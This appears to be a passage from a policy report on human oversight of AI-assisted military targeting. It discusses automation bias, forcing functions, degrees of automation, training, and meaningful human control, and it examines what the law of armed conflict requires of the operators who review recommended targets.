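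Only 28% of the warnings would be real, but each would still lower the chance that a silent aircraft is hostile from 83% to 58%. That is a good reason to look for other evidence before firing. But a crew that receives mostly false warnings may start to ignore them, or may stop trusting an IFF system that works. The main evidence for this measure comes from accident investigations, which show that crews lacked a warning but not how well they would use one.

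### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or must name an alternative diagnosis before they accept the first. In target review, the software could hide its recommendation until the operator has given their own answer.

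Comparing the operator's unaided answer with the aid's also helps to show which cases need checking. In the earlier example, an operator who was right 75% of the time and an aid that was right 90% of the time disagreed on 300 of 1,000 aircraft. If an unaided answer takes one minute and a thorough check takes five, answering every case and checking only the disagreements takes 2,500 minutes, compared with 5,000 for checking every case. The faster method misses the 25 aircraft that both get wrong, or 80 if the same blurred image leads both to the wrong answer.

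According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations when people make separate decisions. But in an experiment with 373 participants who judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, three forcing functions failed to reduce bias. They worked especially badly for people who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

The forcing functions that reduce overreliance most are often the ones people find frustrating or cumbersome. Too much interruption can also add to cognitive load, lower performance or reduce trust. Asking operators to answer before they see the aid's answer may increase algorithm aversion, because people tend to defend what they have said. If the operator in the example keeps their first answer in 100 random disagreements, they avoid 25 of the aid's errors but reject 75 of its correct answers. Asking for an answer first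 suits planned targets better than air defence, where even one extra minute may be too long.

In independent verification, a second person checks the target against evidence from another source, preferably without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. This can catch errors that a second look at the same screen would miss, such as the outdated map at Minab. The check can take minutes, or hours if someone has to request a new image. It may also lead staff to reject correct recommendations because no second source is available.

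#### When explanations help

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations, a popular remedy for overreliance on AI, reduced it only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. If a system labels a vehicle a rocket launcher because it carries four tubes, a reviewer can check that quickly, but a claim that a man's phone use resembles a militant's is much harder to check.

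Explanations increase misplaced trust when they sound convincing and people cannot easily check them. In the language-model experiment, they made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Explanations can also counter algorithm aversion, as they did in the Israeli targeting study, so designers should test them with both correct and incorrect recommendations.

### How much the software should do

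Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided automated work into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a Patriot battery, software could detect the aircraft, label it hostile, recommend firing and launch the missile. Software can also do more or less of the work at each stage. When choosing an action, for example, it can list several options, recommend one, or decide by itself unless the operator objects.

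*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared two of these stages in an experiment with 27 pilots. The pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed the icing problem, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots with a wrong aid did worse than those without one, especially if they had the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar.

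*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) also used a simulation, this one of choosing and attacking targets. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to them than when it did everything. Both forms of automation reduced tracking error compared with manual operation. Pilots could therefore get much of the benefit of automation and still keep the final decision.

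#### The trade-off between routine work and failure

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the result as a trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and left people less able to cope when the automation failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

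Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment and then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

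The correlation with performance after a breakdown was much stronger, at −0.90, among experiments in which automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Six experiments made that comparison, but only two appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and co-authors from the meta-analysis ran both. The figure is therefore weak evidence for a firm boundary between analysis and recommendation, although the results for pilots with wrong command displays also suggest one.

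Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The breakdown figures also come from people who had to take over after the automation stopped working. Their situation is closer to that of a Patriot crew whose software crashes than to that of an analyst who receives a wrong target from software that seems to work normally.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among expert operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator. The operators followed test procedures with the help of software that varied in its degree of automation. More automation did not worsen their handling of faults, and one measure of situation awareness improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect was of little use to designers of complex systems. They also argue that such systems are essentially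 unpredictable, so general rules about automation cannot predict how people will perform in them.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested a fault in a plant valve, not in the software, and that software that keeps working might well help people manage such a fault. The study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each order of conditions, which may have been too few to detect a difference. The situation awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings mattered, not whether they knew the current values. Operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt less involved as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect occurs in complex real work.

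The case for leaving the choice of action to people is stronger for planned strikes, where commanders can often accept a delay, than for a large missile attack. Leaving the choice to people slows routine work, and it can also lead to more errors overall if the software is more accurate than they are.

### Relieving an overloaded operator

Adaptive automation changes what the software does according to the operator's workload. It could delay routine messages when the operator is busy. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed filtering information this way, or giving a new task to whoever had the most spare capacity.

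Software must first detect that the operator is overloaded. St. John, Kobus and colleagues, in *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, tested 20 workload gauges on people who monitored 6 to 24 aircraft tracks at a time in a simplified naval air-defence task. Eleven gauges detected changes in task demands, but most of these worked for only some participants. Gauges of general arousal, such as heart rate and sweating, did not work. Two of the most consistent gauges measured mouse clicks and mouse pressure, which may show how much the operator is doing rather than how much more they could manage.

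Later equipment has not solved this. *Real-Time Pilot Mental Workload Prediction Through the Fusion of Psychophysiological Signals* (Masters, 2023) combined measures of brain oxygen, heartbeat, skin, breathing and eye movements, and tested the system on ten military helicopter pilots and ten students in a simulator. The system's predictions had an average correlation of 0.36 with the workload participants reported, so they explained only about 13% of the variation.

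Adaptive automation could also make automation bias worse. If the software starts choosing targets when the operator is overloaded, it takes over decisions just when the operator is least able to check them. Delaying routine messages is safer, although the software might delay an important one by mistake.

#### More people or fewer targets

A second operator can shorten a queue dramatically. In the earlier model, one operator who received 36 alerts an hour and spent 90 seconds on each took an average of 15 minutes to clear an alert. For two operators who share one queue, the formula is

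average time to clear an alert = 1/[μ(1 − ρ²)]

where μ is the number of alerts that one operator can handle per hour and ρ is the share of time each is busy. Here μ is 40 and ρ is 0.45, so the average falls to less than two minutes. But if both operators must examine every alert, each again faces 36 an hour and the queue does not get shorter. Commanders have to decide whether they need the extra person for speed or for a second opinion.

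Limiting the number of targets per reviewer protects the time for each decision. If a proper review takes ten minutes, one person can complete 48 in an eight-hour shift with no breaks. At that rate, the 1,500 targets a day that Colonel Pickler described would require 32 reviewers. Ten reviewers could examine only 480, and the unit would have to leave the rest, some of which might be real threats.

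Operators' estimates of how much they can handle are a poor basis for a limit on their workload. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators believed they could manage an average of 7.54 drones with an AI adviser and 6.83 without. These figures measure confidence, not how many mistakes the operators would make. A better way to set the limit would be to show reviewers known errors at different speeds and find the speed at which they begin to miss more of them.

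### Training habits and crews

Training can show operators failures that they would rarely meet on duty. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 cases, an operator who spends 90 seconds checking each case finds one error in 25 hours. If an instructor sets the aid to be wrong in one case in 20, the operator can see an error every half hour. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey asked 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with a diagnostic aid. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly.

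Too many deliberate errors can cause algorithm aversion. The Australian trainees whose labels were wrong half the time had good reason to ignore them, but the same habit would be harmful with a better system. Instructors can tell trainees that some errors are deliberate and how often the real system fails. They can also concentrate the deliberate errors in conditions where the real system tends to fail, such as jamming or unfamiliar terrain, so that trainees learn when to doubt it.

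Practice without the aid prepares a crew to take over if it fails. If instructors record the results, operators also learn how their own accuracy compares with the aid's. The breakdown results in the meta-analysis suggest why such practice matters, but not how much is enough. The practice takes up training time, and operators who become confident in their own skill may reject good advice more often.

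CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their role, and that units renew their certification regularly. It also wants a designated officer in each unit to record system flaws and user mistakes.

Crews can also catch errors if members know that they must challenge a doubtful decision. If three people each have an independent 30% chance of noticing that a track is wrong, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them notices. If each person speaks up only half the time after noticing, the chance that anyone speaks falls to 39%. Some people on the Gettysburg did call for a ceasefire, so a crew also needs a rule about what happens after someone objects. For example, one objection could oblige the commander to check one named source before firing, if time allows. The check could take only seconds, but a false objection during a missile attack could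 get people killed.

### Recent Air Force trials

The US Air Force tested AI planning software in a series of trials called DASH in 2025. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that machines in the second trial made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without AI. In the third trial, according to Nellis Air Force Base, software produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The base also described the software as up to 90% faster, but cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave almost two minutes, not under one.

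The Air Force team told reporters that it had observed no hallucinations, meaning invented information, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported hallucinations in the service's tests. The two accounts may concern different trials.

These results compare the best software with typical human performance, and they measure the quality of plans rather than how well people reviewed them. The published figures do not show how many of the invalid plans would have been accepted by staff.

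Armed forces could adapt the design of an emergency-medicine experiment, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), in which 35 participants each judged 12 urgent cases. They had no AI support in three cases, an AI summary in three, and both a summary and a recommendation in six. The researchers deliberately made the system right only 75% of the time to observe how people responded to wrong advice. A military version could use trained crews to compare status displays, forcing functions and time limits.

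### Comparing the measures

The ratings below reflect how well the evidence supports each measure for military operators, so a strong result with students or civilian pilots counts for less.

| Measure | Error it reduces | Strength of evidence | Time it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the age, source and disagreement of data | Trust in a poorly supported label | Limited: a language-model experiment supports sources and visible inconsistencies | A glance, or longer to open a source |
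| Show live confidence | Too much or too little reliance | Mixed: it helped pilots but made soldiers less cautious | A glance |
| Warn of sensor failure | Misreading of missing data | Weak: mainly accident investigations | Seconds, plus time lost to false warnings |
| Ask for an answer before showing advice | Errors of commission | Mixed: it often works but failed in one larger test | The time of one unaided judgement |
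| Verify with an independent source | Acceptance of false or outdated records | Weak: mainly real cases and calculations | Minutes to hours |
| Explain recommendations | Errors of commission, if people can check the explanation easily | Moderate outside the military, with a known risk of misplaced trust | Seconds to minutes |
| Leave the choice of action to people | Commission, and poor recovery from failure | Moderate for students and pilots, disputed for experts in complex work | Slower routine decisions |
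| Adapt automation to workload | Missed signals under overload | Weak: gauges are unreliable for many people | Little if the gauge works, but setup takes time |
| Add staff or limit targets | Late or hurried decisions | Weak: mainly calculations | More staff hours or fewer targets reviewed |
| Train with deliberate errors | Too little checking | Limited: a small laboratory experiment | Training hours and more checking on duty |
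| Practise without the aid | Poor performance after a failure | Weak: indirect evidence from failure experiments | Training hours |
| Require crew members to challenge doubtful decisions | Mistakes that someone noticed but nobody corrected | Weak: mainly accident investigations | Seconds for each challenge, plus training |

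## What meaningful human control requires of an operator

Since 2013, campaigners, philosophers and military analysts have argued under the name "meaningful human control" about how much understanding, time and power an operator needs before a decision is really theirs. Better displays, training and staffing can help the operator judge a recommendation, but they don't determine where that threshold lies.

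### A promise that needed a definition

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by the campaign group Article 36. A British minister had just told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting a drone fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and as legal if the software assessed the target properly. Article 36 replied that the minister's promise meant little without a definition of human control, because someone sets limits on the mission of even a fully autonomous weapon.

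The group named three requirements for each individual attack. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's likely effects and the reason for suggesting the target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

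People soon dropped the words "individual attacks", as UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*. The omission matters because control over a weapon system could mean only that someone can switch it off, whereas control over individual attacks requires someone to consider each one.

In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, another non-governmental group, set a higher standard, under which commanders would have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that even an attack with a thrown stone could never be aborted after the throw. They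 wanted a definition that fitted weapons already in accepted use, such as missiles that pilots fire at aircraft they can see only on their instruments.

One definition of meaningful human control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions and to know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires a weapon designed and tested for effective human control, and operators trained to exercise that control. Someone who fires a weapon by pressing a button every time a light bulb comes on does not meet this definition, because they act without knowing anything about the target.

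### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the main philosophical account. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that led to it would have responded to good reasons against it, and if that process was their own. The paper extends this theory to people and machines that act together, and derives two conditions.

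One condition for meaningful human control is tracking, which requires the whole system, operators included, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons. The test is what would happen if the facts were different. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them, and the attack would have to stop if their presence was a reason to stop. A system can fail this test while giving correct answers. For example, an image classifier that told wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

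At Uruzgan, the screeners reported children, but the crew and the air controller explained the report away. The facts reached the people who decided but did not change the decision. At Minab, if the preliminary account is right, the failure came earlier, because the outdated map looked the same whether the building held soldiers or pupils.

The other condition is tracing. At least one person who helped to design or use the system must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The choice that makes someone responsible can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

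The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose programmers know that a weapon confuses tractors with armoured vehicles, but regard its use as the commander's responsibility. The commander accepts that responsibility but has had too little training to know about this flaw. Nobody satisfies the condition, although everyone means well. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

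An attack can be under human control in this sense and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it, and is guilty for that reason. The system may also track the reasons of designers or lawmakers instead of the operator's, so in principle a weapon could be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven judged in 2018 that the robots of the time could not meet the tracking condition on a changing battlefield, but did not rule out that later ones might.

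Their account does not say how reliably a system must respond to the facts, or whose reasons count when people disagree. An engineer who wants a minimum standard to test against has to find it elsewhere.

### Objections to the wording

Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that even supporters of a legal requirement of meaningful human control have not agreed on its content. Horowitz and Scharre feared that the phrase, if left undefined, would become an "empty platitude" that appears to solve the problem.

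United States policy instead requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Miller (2021) quotes it in *Command Responsibility*. Miller also cites an American official, Karl Chang, who told a UN meeting in 2019 that he doubted anyone could determine what level of control the law requires. Kahn defends the American wording because it covers every kind of military AI and keeps people responsible without obliging them to intervene when doing so would cause harm.

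*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the term "control" with "command". The paper argues that it is paradoxical to build autonomous systems and then restrict them until they satisfy a control requirement. This is less of a paradox than it sounds, because a drone that can search for ten hours is still useful if its commander limits it to one hour.

Replacing "meaningful" with another word does little to make the standard measurable. "Appropriate" is just as vague, and Article 36 has listed "appropriate" and "necessary" among other terms for the same or similar ideas. The substantive disagreement is about whether a person must consider every attack or may approve attacks in advance.

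### Conditions that someone could check

Together, these proposals suggest five conditions that an inspector could check. These conditions mean different things for a person who approves recommended targets and for one who supervises an autonomous weapon.

| Condition | Approving recommended targets | Supervising an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Enough information | The reviewer can see why the software chose this target, how old the evidence is and what it omits | The supervisor knows where the weapon is searching, what it may attack and which sensors are failing |
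| Enough time | A proper check fits into the time allowed for each target | The supervisor can judge and veto before launch |
| Ability to detect an error | The reviewer rejects wrong targets much more often than correct ones | The supervisor stops false engagements in drills, even late in a long watch |
| Power to refuse | A refusal stops the attack and brings no penalty | The stop control works in time, even over a poor radio link |
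| Fitting responsibility | The reviewer answers for what they could have found out | The supervisor answers for launches they could have recognised as wrong and stopped |

Horowitz and Scharre do not expect any one person to have all the information. A pilot may rely on the lawyers and planners who approved a target, as long as this is not blind trust. An inspector could list the facts that made a completed attack lawful and ask who knew each of them at the time. This would reveal any fact that nobody knew because everyone relied on a colleague to know it.

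To detect an error, people also need information from outside the system. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues that their oversight may be an illusion if they see only the data the machine has.

An inspector should not use the share of refusals as a measure of control. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
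| Wrong targets rejected | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Correct targets rejected | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Total rejected | 100 | 105 |
| Share of accepted targets that are wrong | 10% | 4.5% |

Operators A and B refuse recommendations almost equally often. But A's refusals are unrelated to whether the target is wrong, so the list A accepts has the same error rate as the list A received, while B's review cuts the error rate by more than half. Telling the two operators apart requires planting recommendations known to be wrong, or finding out later whether real ones were right.

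Drills can test a supervisor in the same way, but it takes many of them. A supervisor who would miss 26% of false launches still has about a 5% chance of stopping ten out of ten. After 60 drills without a miss, the inspector could be about 95% confident that the supervisor's true miss rate was no higher than 5%. Even then, people who expect a drill may be more alert than on an ordinary night.

An operator needs more than a reject button to be able to refuse a recommendation. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, says people need training, time, authority and institutional support to question recommendations and not simply approve them. If a rejected target goes to another reviewer until somebody accepts it, no reviewer can stop the attack by refusing. A supervisor can no longer intervene once the weapon cannot receive a signal, which may happen at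 launch for a simple interceptor or when a drone flies behind a hill.

Responsibility should follow from the other four conditions. According to ESIL's *What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, the basic purpose of human control over weapons is to keep people responsible for the use of force. Control serves that purpose only if the person named as responsible had some way to prevent the harm. A reviewer whose only map shows a barracks deserves less blame than one who ignores a visible school bus.

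### Twenty seconds to stop a launch

Having enough time is the hardest condition for a supervisor to meet. In an invented example, a ship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will arrive in 50 seconds. The software needs 10 seconds to track and classify it, and the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it. The ship must therefore launch no later than 30 seconds after detection, which leaves the supervisor 20 seconds after classification to judge the label and decide whether to veto the launch.

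A fast jet can approach at a similar speed, so the supervisor needs to rule out a friendly aircraft. If the supervisor takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to compare altitude, speed and IFF, and 5 to decide and press the button, the judgement takes 15 seconds, which leaves too little time for a 15-second radio call to another ship. If 15 seconds is only the average, and the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, about one judgement in ten will take longer than 20 seconds.

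The supervisor loses another 3.3 seconds for each kilometre of lost detection range. Detection at 12 kilometres leaves 10 seconds, and detection at 9 kilometres leaves none. If two missiles arrive together and the supervisor judges them one after the other, there are 10 seconds for each.

If time runs out, a weapon with a human on the loop launches, while one with a human in the loop holds fire. Suppose the supervisor is always right when there is enough time, but runs out of time in one case in ten. The software has labelled 1,000 objects as missiles, and some of them are really friendly jets:

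| | 990 missiles, 10 jets | 10 missiles, 990 jets |
|---|---|---|
| Launch unless vetoed | 1 jet attacked | 99 jets attacked |
| Launch only with consent | 99 missiles not intercepted | 1 missile not intercepted |

Automatic launch is much the safer choice in the left-hand column but a disaster in the right-hand one, where the software is bad and the sky is full of friendly aircraft. The supervisor cannot tell in 20 seconds which column applies. Somebody has to estimate that beforehand, from tests of the software and from the expected traffic, and then choose the mode. Patriot crews faced the same choice because their system had both kinds of mode.

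This supervisor has time for one quick check of information already on the screen. Whether that check amounts to meaningful control depends mostly on earlier preparation. Someone must have put an independent source on the display, made sure a failed sensor triggers a warning, and given the supervisor enough practice to finish the check in time.

### Control before activation

Some analysts conclude that people's real control lies in the earlier decisions. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with supervised defensive weapons that can fire without approval for each target. People control these weapons by setting the rules for firing, deciding when to switch them on and watching them while they run.

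The legal scholar Roorda goes further. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, he argues that commanders who follow NATO's targeting procedures can keep an autonomous weapon under control even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. In his view, the weapon carries out the commanders' decision if they use it only where it behaves as they intend, and they are to blame if they use it elsewhere. Peter Asaro, a critic of such weapons, insists that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens.

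Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among three groups. Designers choose the training data and the display. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, and can limit the area, the types of target and the time. Operators guide the weapon, observe it and stop it if necessary, but in some ways they have the least control. Long watches, machine speeds and displays that hide uncertainty can make their intervention symbolic. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook would judge a weapon by time, geography and discernment, which are similar to the limits commanders can set.

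Suppose a drone is searching for armoured vehicles. In each square kilometre it covers, a civilian vehicle that could be mistaken for one appears on average once every 100 hours, and the drone wrongly attacks 5% of those it encounters. If it searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, it will encounter two such vehicles on average and make one wrongful attack per 10 missions. If the commander limits it to 10 square kilometres for half an hour, it will average one per 400 missions. These limits reduce the risk by a factor of 40 without requiring anyone to watch the drone.

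But the calculation depends on the commander's estimate of civilian traffic. If people flee a nearby town along a road through the search area, traffic there could rise 40-fold, and the risk per mission would return to 0.1. Only someone who sees the change and can still stop the drone could prevent the additional attacks.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept Roorda's point that people can control a weapon from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Requiring commanders to know all this doesn't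 ensure that they do.

### Approval in form only

The opposing worry is that a person at the end of this process has no real control but takes the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank. Operators inferred it from the level in another tank, got it wrong and shut off emergency pumps that would have helped. Early news reports blamed human error, although managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging. She also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and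 the automation handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion.

A target reviewer could end up in the same position. After a wrongful strike, the analyst who clicked "accept" is much easier to find than the engineer who chose the training data or the commander who set the pace. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) warns that time pressure may make human oversight more formal than meaningful. On this view, a person who cannot check the system's advice should not count as a safeguard.

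Defenders of AI-assisted targeting can reply that a weak check may still save lives. A reviewer who catches only one wrong target in five is better than no reviewer, provided commanders don't relax other precautions because the reviewer is there. Unfair blame is a reason to change how militaries investigate mistakes, but not necessarily to give up the software. Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and says not every automated system creates a moral crumple zone. Military investigators sometimes look beyond the operator, as they did after the Uruzgan strike and the Gettysburg incident.

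### Fewer wrongful deaths

The defenders begin with human errors, such as those behind the Vincennes disaster and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Kahn argues that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can add to the load on people under stress. She would rather rely on testing, doctrine and training, which militaries can impose on their own personnel. The lawyer Tim McFarland, quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), finds no rule in the law of war that necessarily excludes some reliance on machines. The defenders say that if the aim is fewer wrongful deaths, requiring human approval is hard to justify when it makes decisions worse.

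This argument depends on figures that militaries have not published, and a lower error rate alone would not be enough to support it. Suppose staff without AI carry out 100 strikes, 8 of them wrongful, and AI lowers the rate to 5 in every 100. If the software also lets staff carry out 300 strikes in the same period, wrongful strikes rise from 8 to 15. The defenders could answer that a faster campaign may end the war sooner, but they would have to show that it did.

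Critics also raise moral objections that do not depend on numbers. Article 36 argues that weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement, not a technical problem with a definite solution, and that the law's force comes from people choosing to comply with it. Some opponents, including the Holy See, consider it wrong for a machine to have power over life and death, however accurate it becomes.

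Evidence could settle several of these disputes. Testing reviewers with planted errors would show how well they catch wrong targets, and comparing records of similar strikes with and without AI would show whether the software reduces civilian deaths. Trials in unfamiliar terrain and against an opponent trying to deceive the sensors would show whether limits set in advance still hold. Reviewing past inquiries could show how often investigators blamed operators for faults the operators could not have detected.

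Such studies would not determine how many missed missiles are worth accepting to save one friendly jet, or whether a government should allow a weapon to kill someone whom no person has considered individually, even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would.

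## What current and proposed rules ask of operators and their systems

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whether a person or a program proposed the target. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions sets out most of the rules. The United States and Israel never joined that treaty, but they accept its basic duties as customary law, which binds all states. Someone reviewing a recommended target must consider three of those duties: distinction, precautions and proportionality.

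### Distinction

Attackers may aim only at fighters, military objectives, and civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting. If they doubt a person's status, the treaty requires them to treat that person as a civilian. The operator therefore has to judge a person's legal status, whereas recognition software classifies things by how they look. Men with rifles in a truck may be militants, police, or farmers guarding their animals.

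AI can help by finding a rocket launcher in an image that nobody would have opened, or by warning that a building is on a list of hospitals. It can also distort the judgement by turning doubt into a score. If a program gives each of 1,000 men a 90% chance of belonging to an armed group, and the scores are accurate, about 100 of the men do not belong to it. The treaty sets no percentage at which doubt ends, so the reviewer still has to look for evidence about each man. If the software kept a log, an inspector could check whether the reviewer opened that evidence.

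### Precautions

People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Most of the judgement is in deciding what is feasible.

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) relates this duty to Dorsey's warning about software that takes over target selection. Dorsey and Bo argue that such software can limit or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions. Their case study is Israel's reported use of AI since October 2023. Because the Israeli military disputes some of those reports, the article is better evidence of how such software could undermine the duty than of what Israeli units did.

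Verification belongs mainly to the phase when staff develop and rank targets. If they check only the evidence the software supplied, an error can pass into the next phase, where other staff choose the weapon and may assume the target is settled.

Software can also make more precautions feasible. If a platform can bring up a new satellite image in a minute, a commander will find it hard to excuse an attack based on one that is years old. A headquarters that aims for 1,000 decisions an hour leaves little time for such checks, but a commander who chose that pace can hardly argue that it made the checks infeasible.

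This duty is the easiest of the three to inspect. An inspector can ask how old the image was, whether a second source was available and who looked at it. At Minab, an inspector would have asked when anyone had last compared the map with the building. The records would not show how carefully a person had looked.

### Proportionality

An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. No common unit measures both the destruction of a missile and the death of a civilian, so someone has to weigh one against the other.

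Dorsey warns that software may reduce the judgment of whether civilian harm is excessive to arithmetic. One of her examples, the non-combatant casualty cutoff value, predates modern AI. It is a number of expected civilian deaths that militaries have used as a threshold for approving strikes. Suppose that strikes expected to kill more than ten civilians need a general's approval. Software predicts eight deaths from bombing a shed that holds a few rifles, and twelve from attacking a missile crew about to fire on a crowded town. The general would review only the second strike, which may well be lawful, even though the eight deaths from the first would almost certainly be excessive. The threshold only determines who decides, but busy staff could easily treat a figure below it as permission.

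An average can also hide the information a commander most needs. A house that is empty on nine nights out of ten and holds 80 people on the tenth has an expected toll of eight. A commander who knew this would check whether the house was occupied that night. Estimates may also leave out later deaths, such as those caused when a strike cuts off a hospital's water.

Numerical estimates are still useful. If a smaller bomb reduces the estimate from eight deaths to two, staff have a clear reason to use it. Dorsey accepts that AI tools can help militaries protect civilians, although her paper concentrates on the risks. Inspectors can also test estimates against later findings. If staff predicted 100 deaths over 50 strikes and investigators later found 300, the method was badly wrong, though this would not show which strikes were disproportionate.

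### More attacks, all of them lawful

The law applies the proportionality test to each attack separately. Yahli Shereshevsky, who co-wrote the Israeli study of targeting decisions, and the international lawyer Yuval Shany argue that this leaves a gap, because producing lawful targets faster can erode restraint even if nobody breaks the law.

The law permits attacks on a very large number of people and objects, and armed forces have rarely been able to find them all. They had to save their effort for the targets that mattered most. Software removes some of that scarcity. In this invented example, every strike is lawful:

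| | Targets found a day | Strikes a day | Expected civilian deaths per strike | Expected civilian deaths a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual search | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Software, all targets attacked | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Software, safest ten attacked | 100 | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |

The second and third rows involve the same software but differ in what commanders do with the longer list. The law of armed conflict gives commanders a lot of freedom in that decision.

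However, scarcity has not always restrained armies. In the Second World War, air forces that could not find or hit individual factories bombed whole districts. Better targeting might replace cruder attacks as well as lead to new ones.

A government could adopt a policy stricter than the law. It could require commanders to explain what each additional group of targets would achieve, or limit the total civilian harm they may expect from a campaign. But staff may treat a limit as an allowance, as they can with the casualty cutoff. Under either policy, an officer who spares a lawful target could not cite a legal duty to justify that decision if the target later killed friendly soldiers. An inspector could compare the number of strikes and expected deaths with a written limit only if the government had one and disclosed the records.

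### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Designers must build weapons that meet the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the people who authorise or operate these weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

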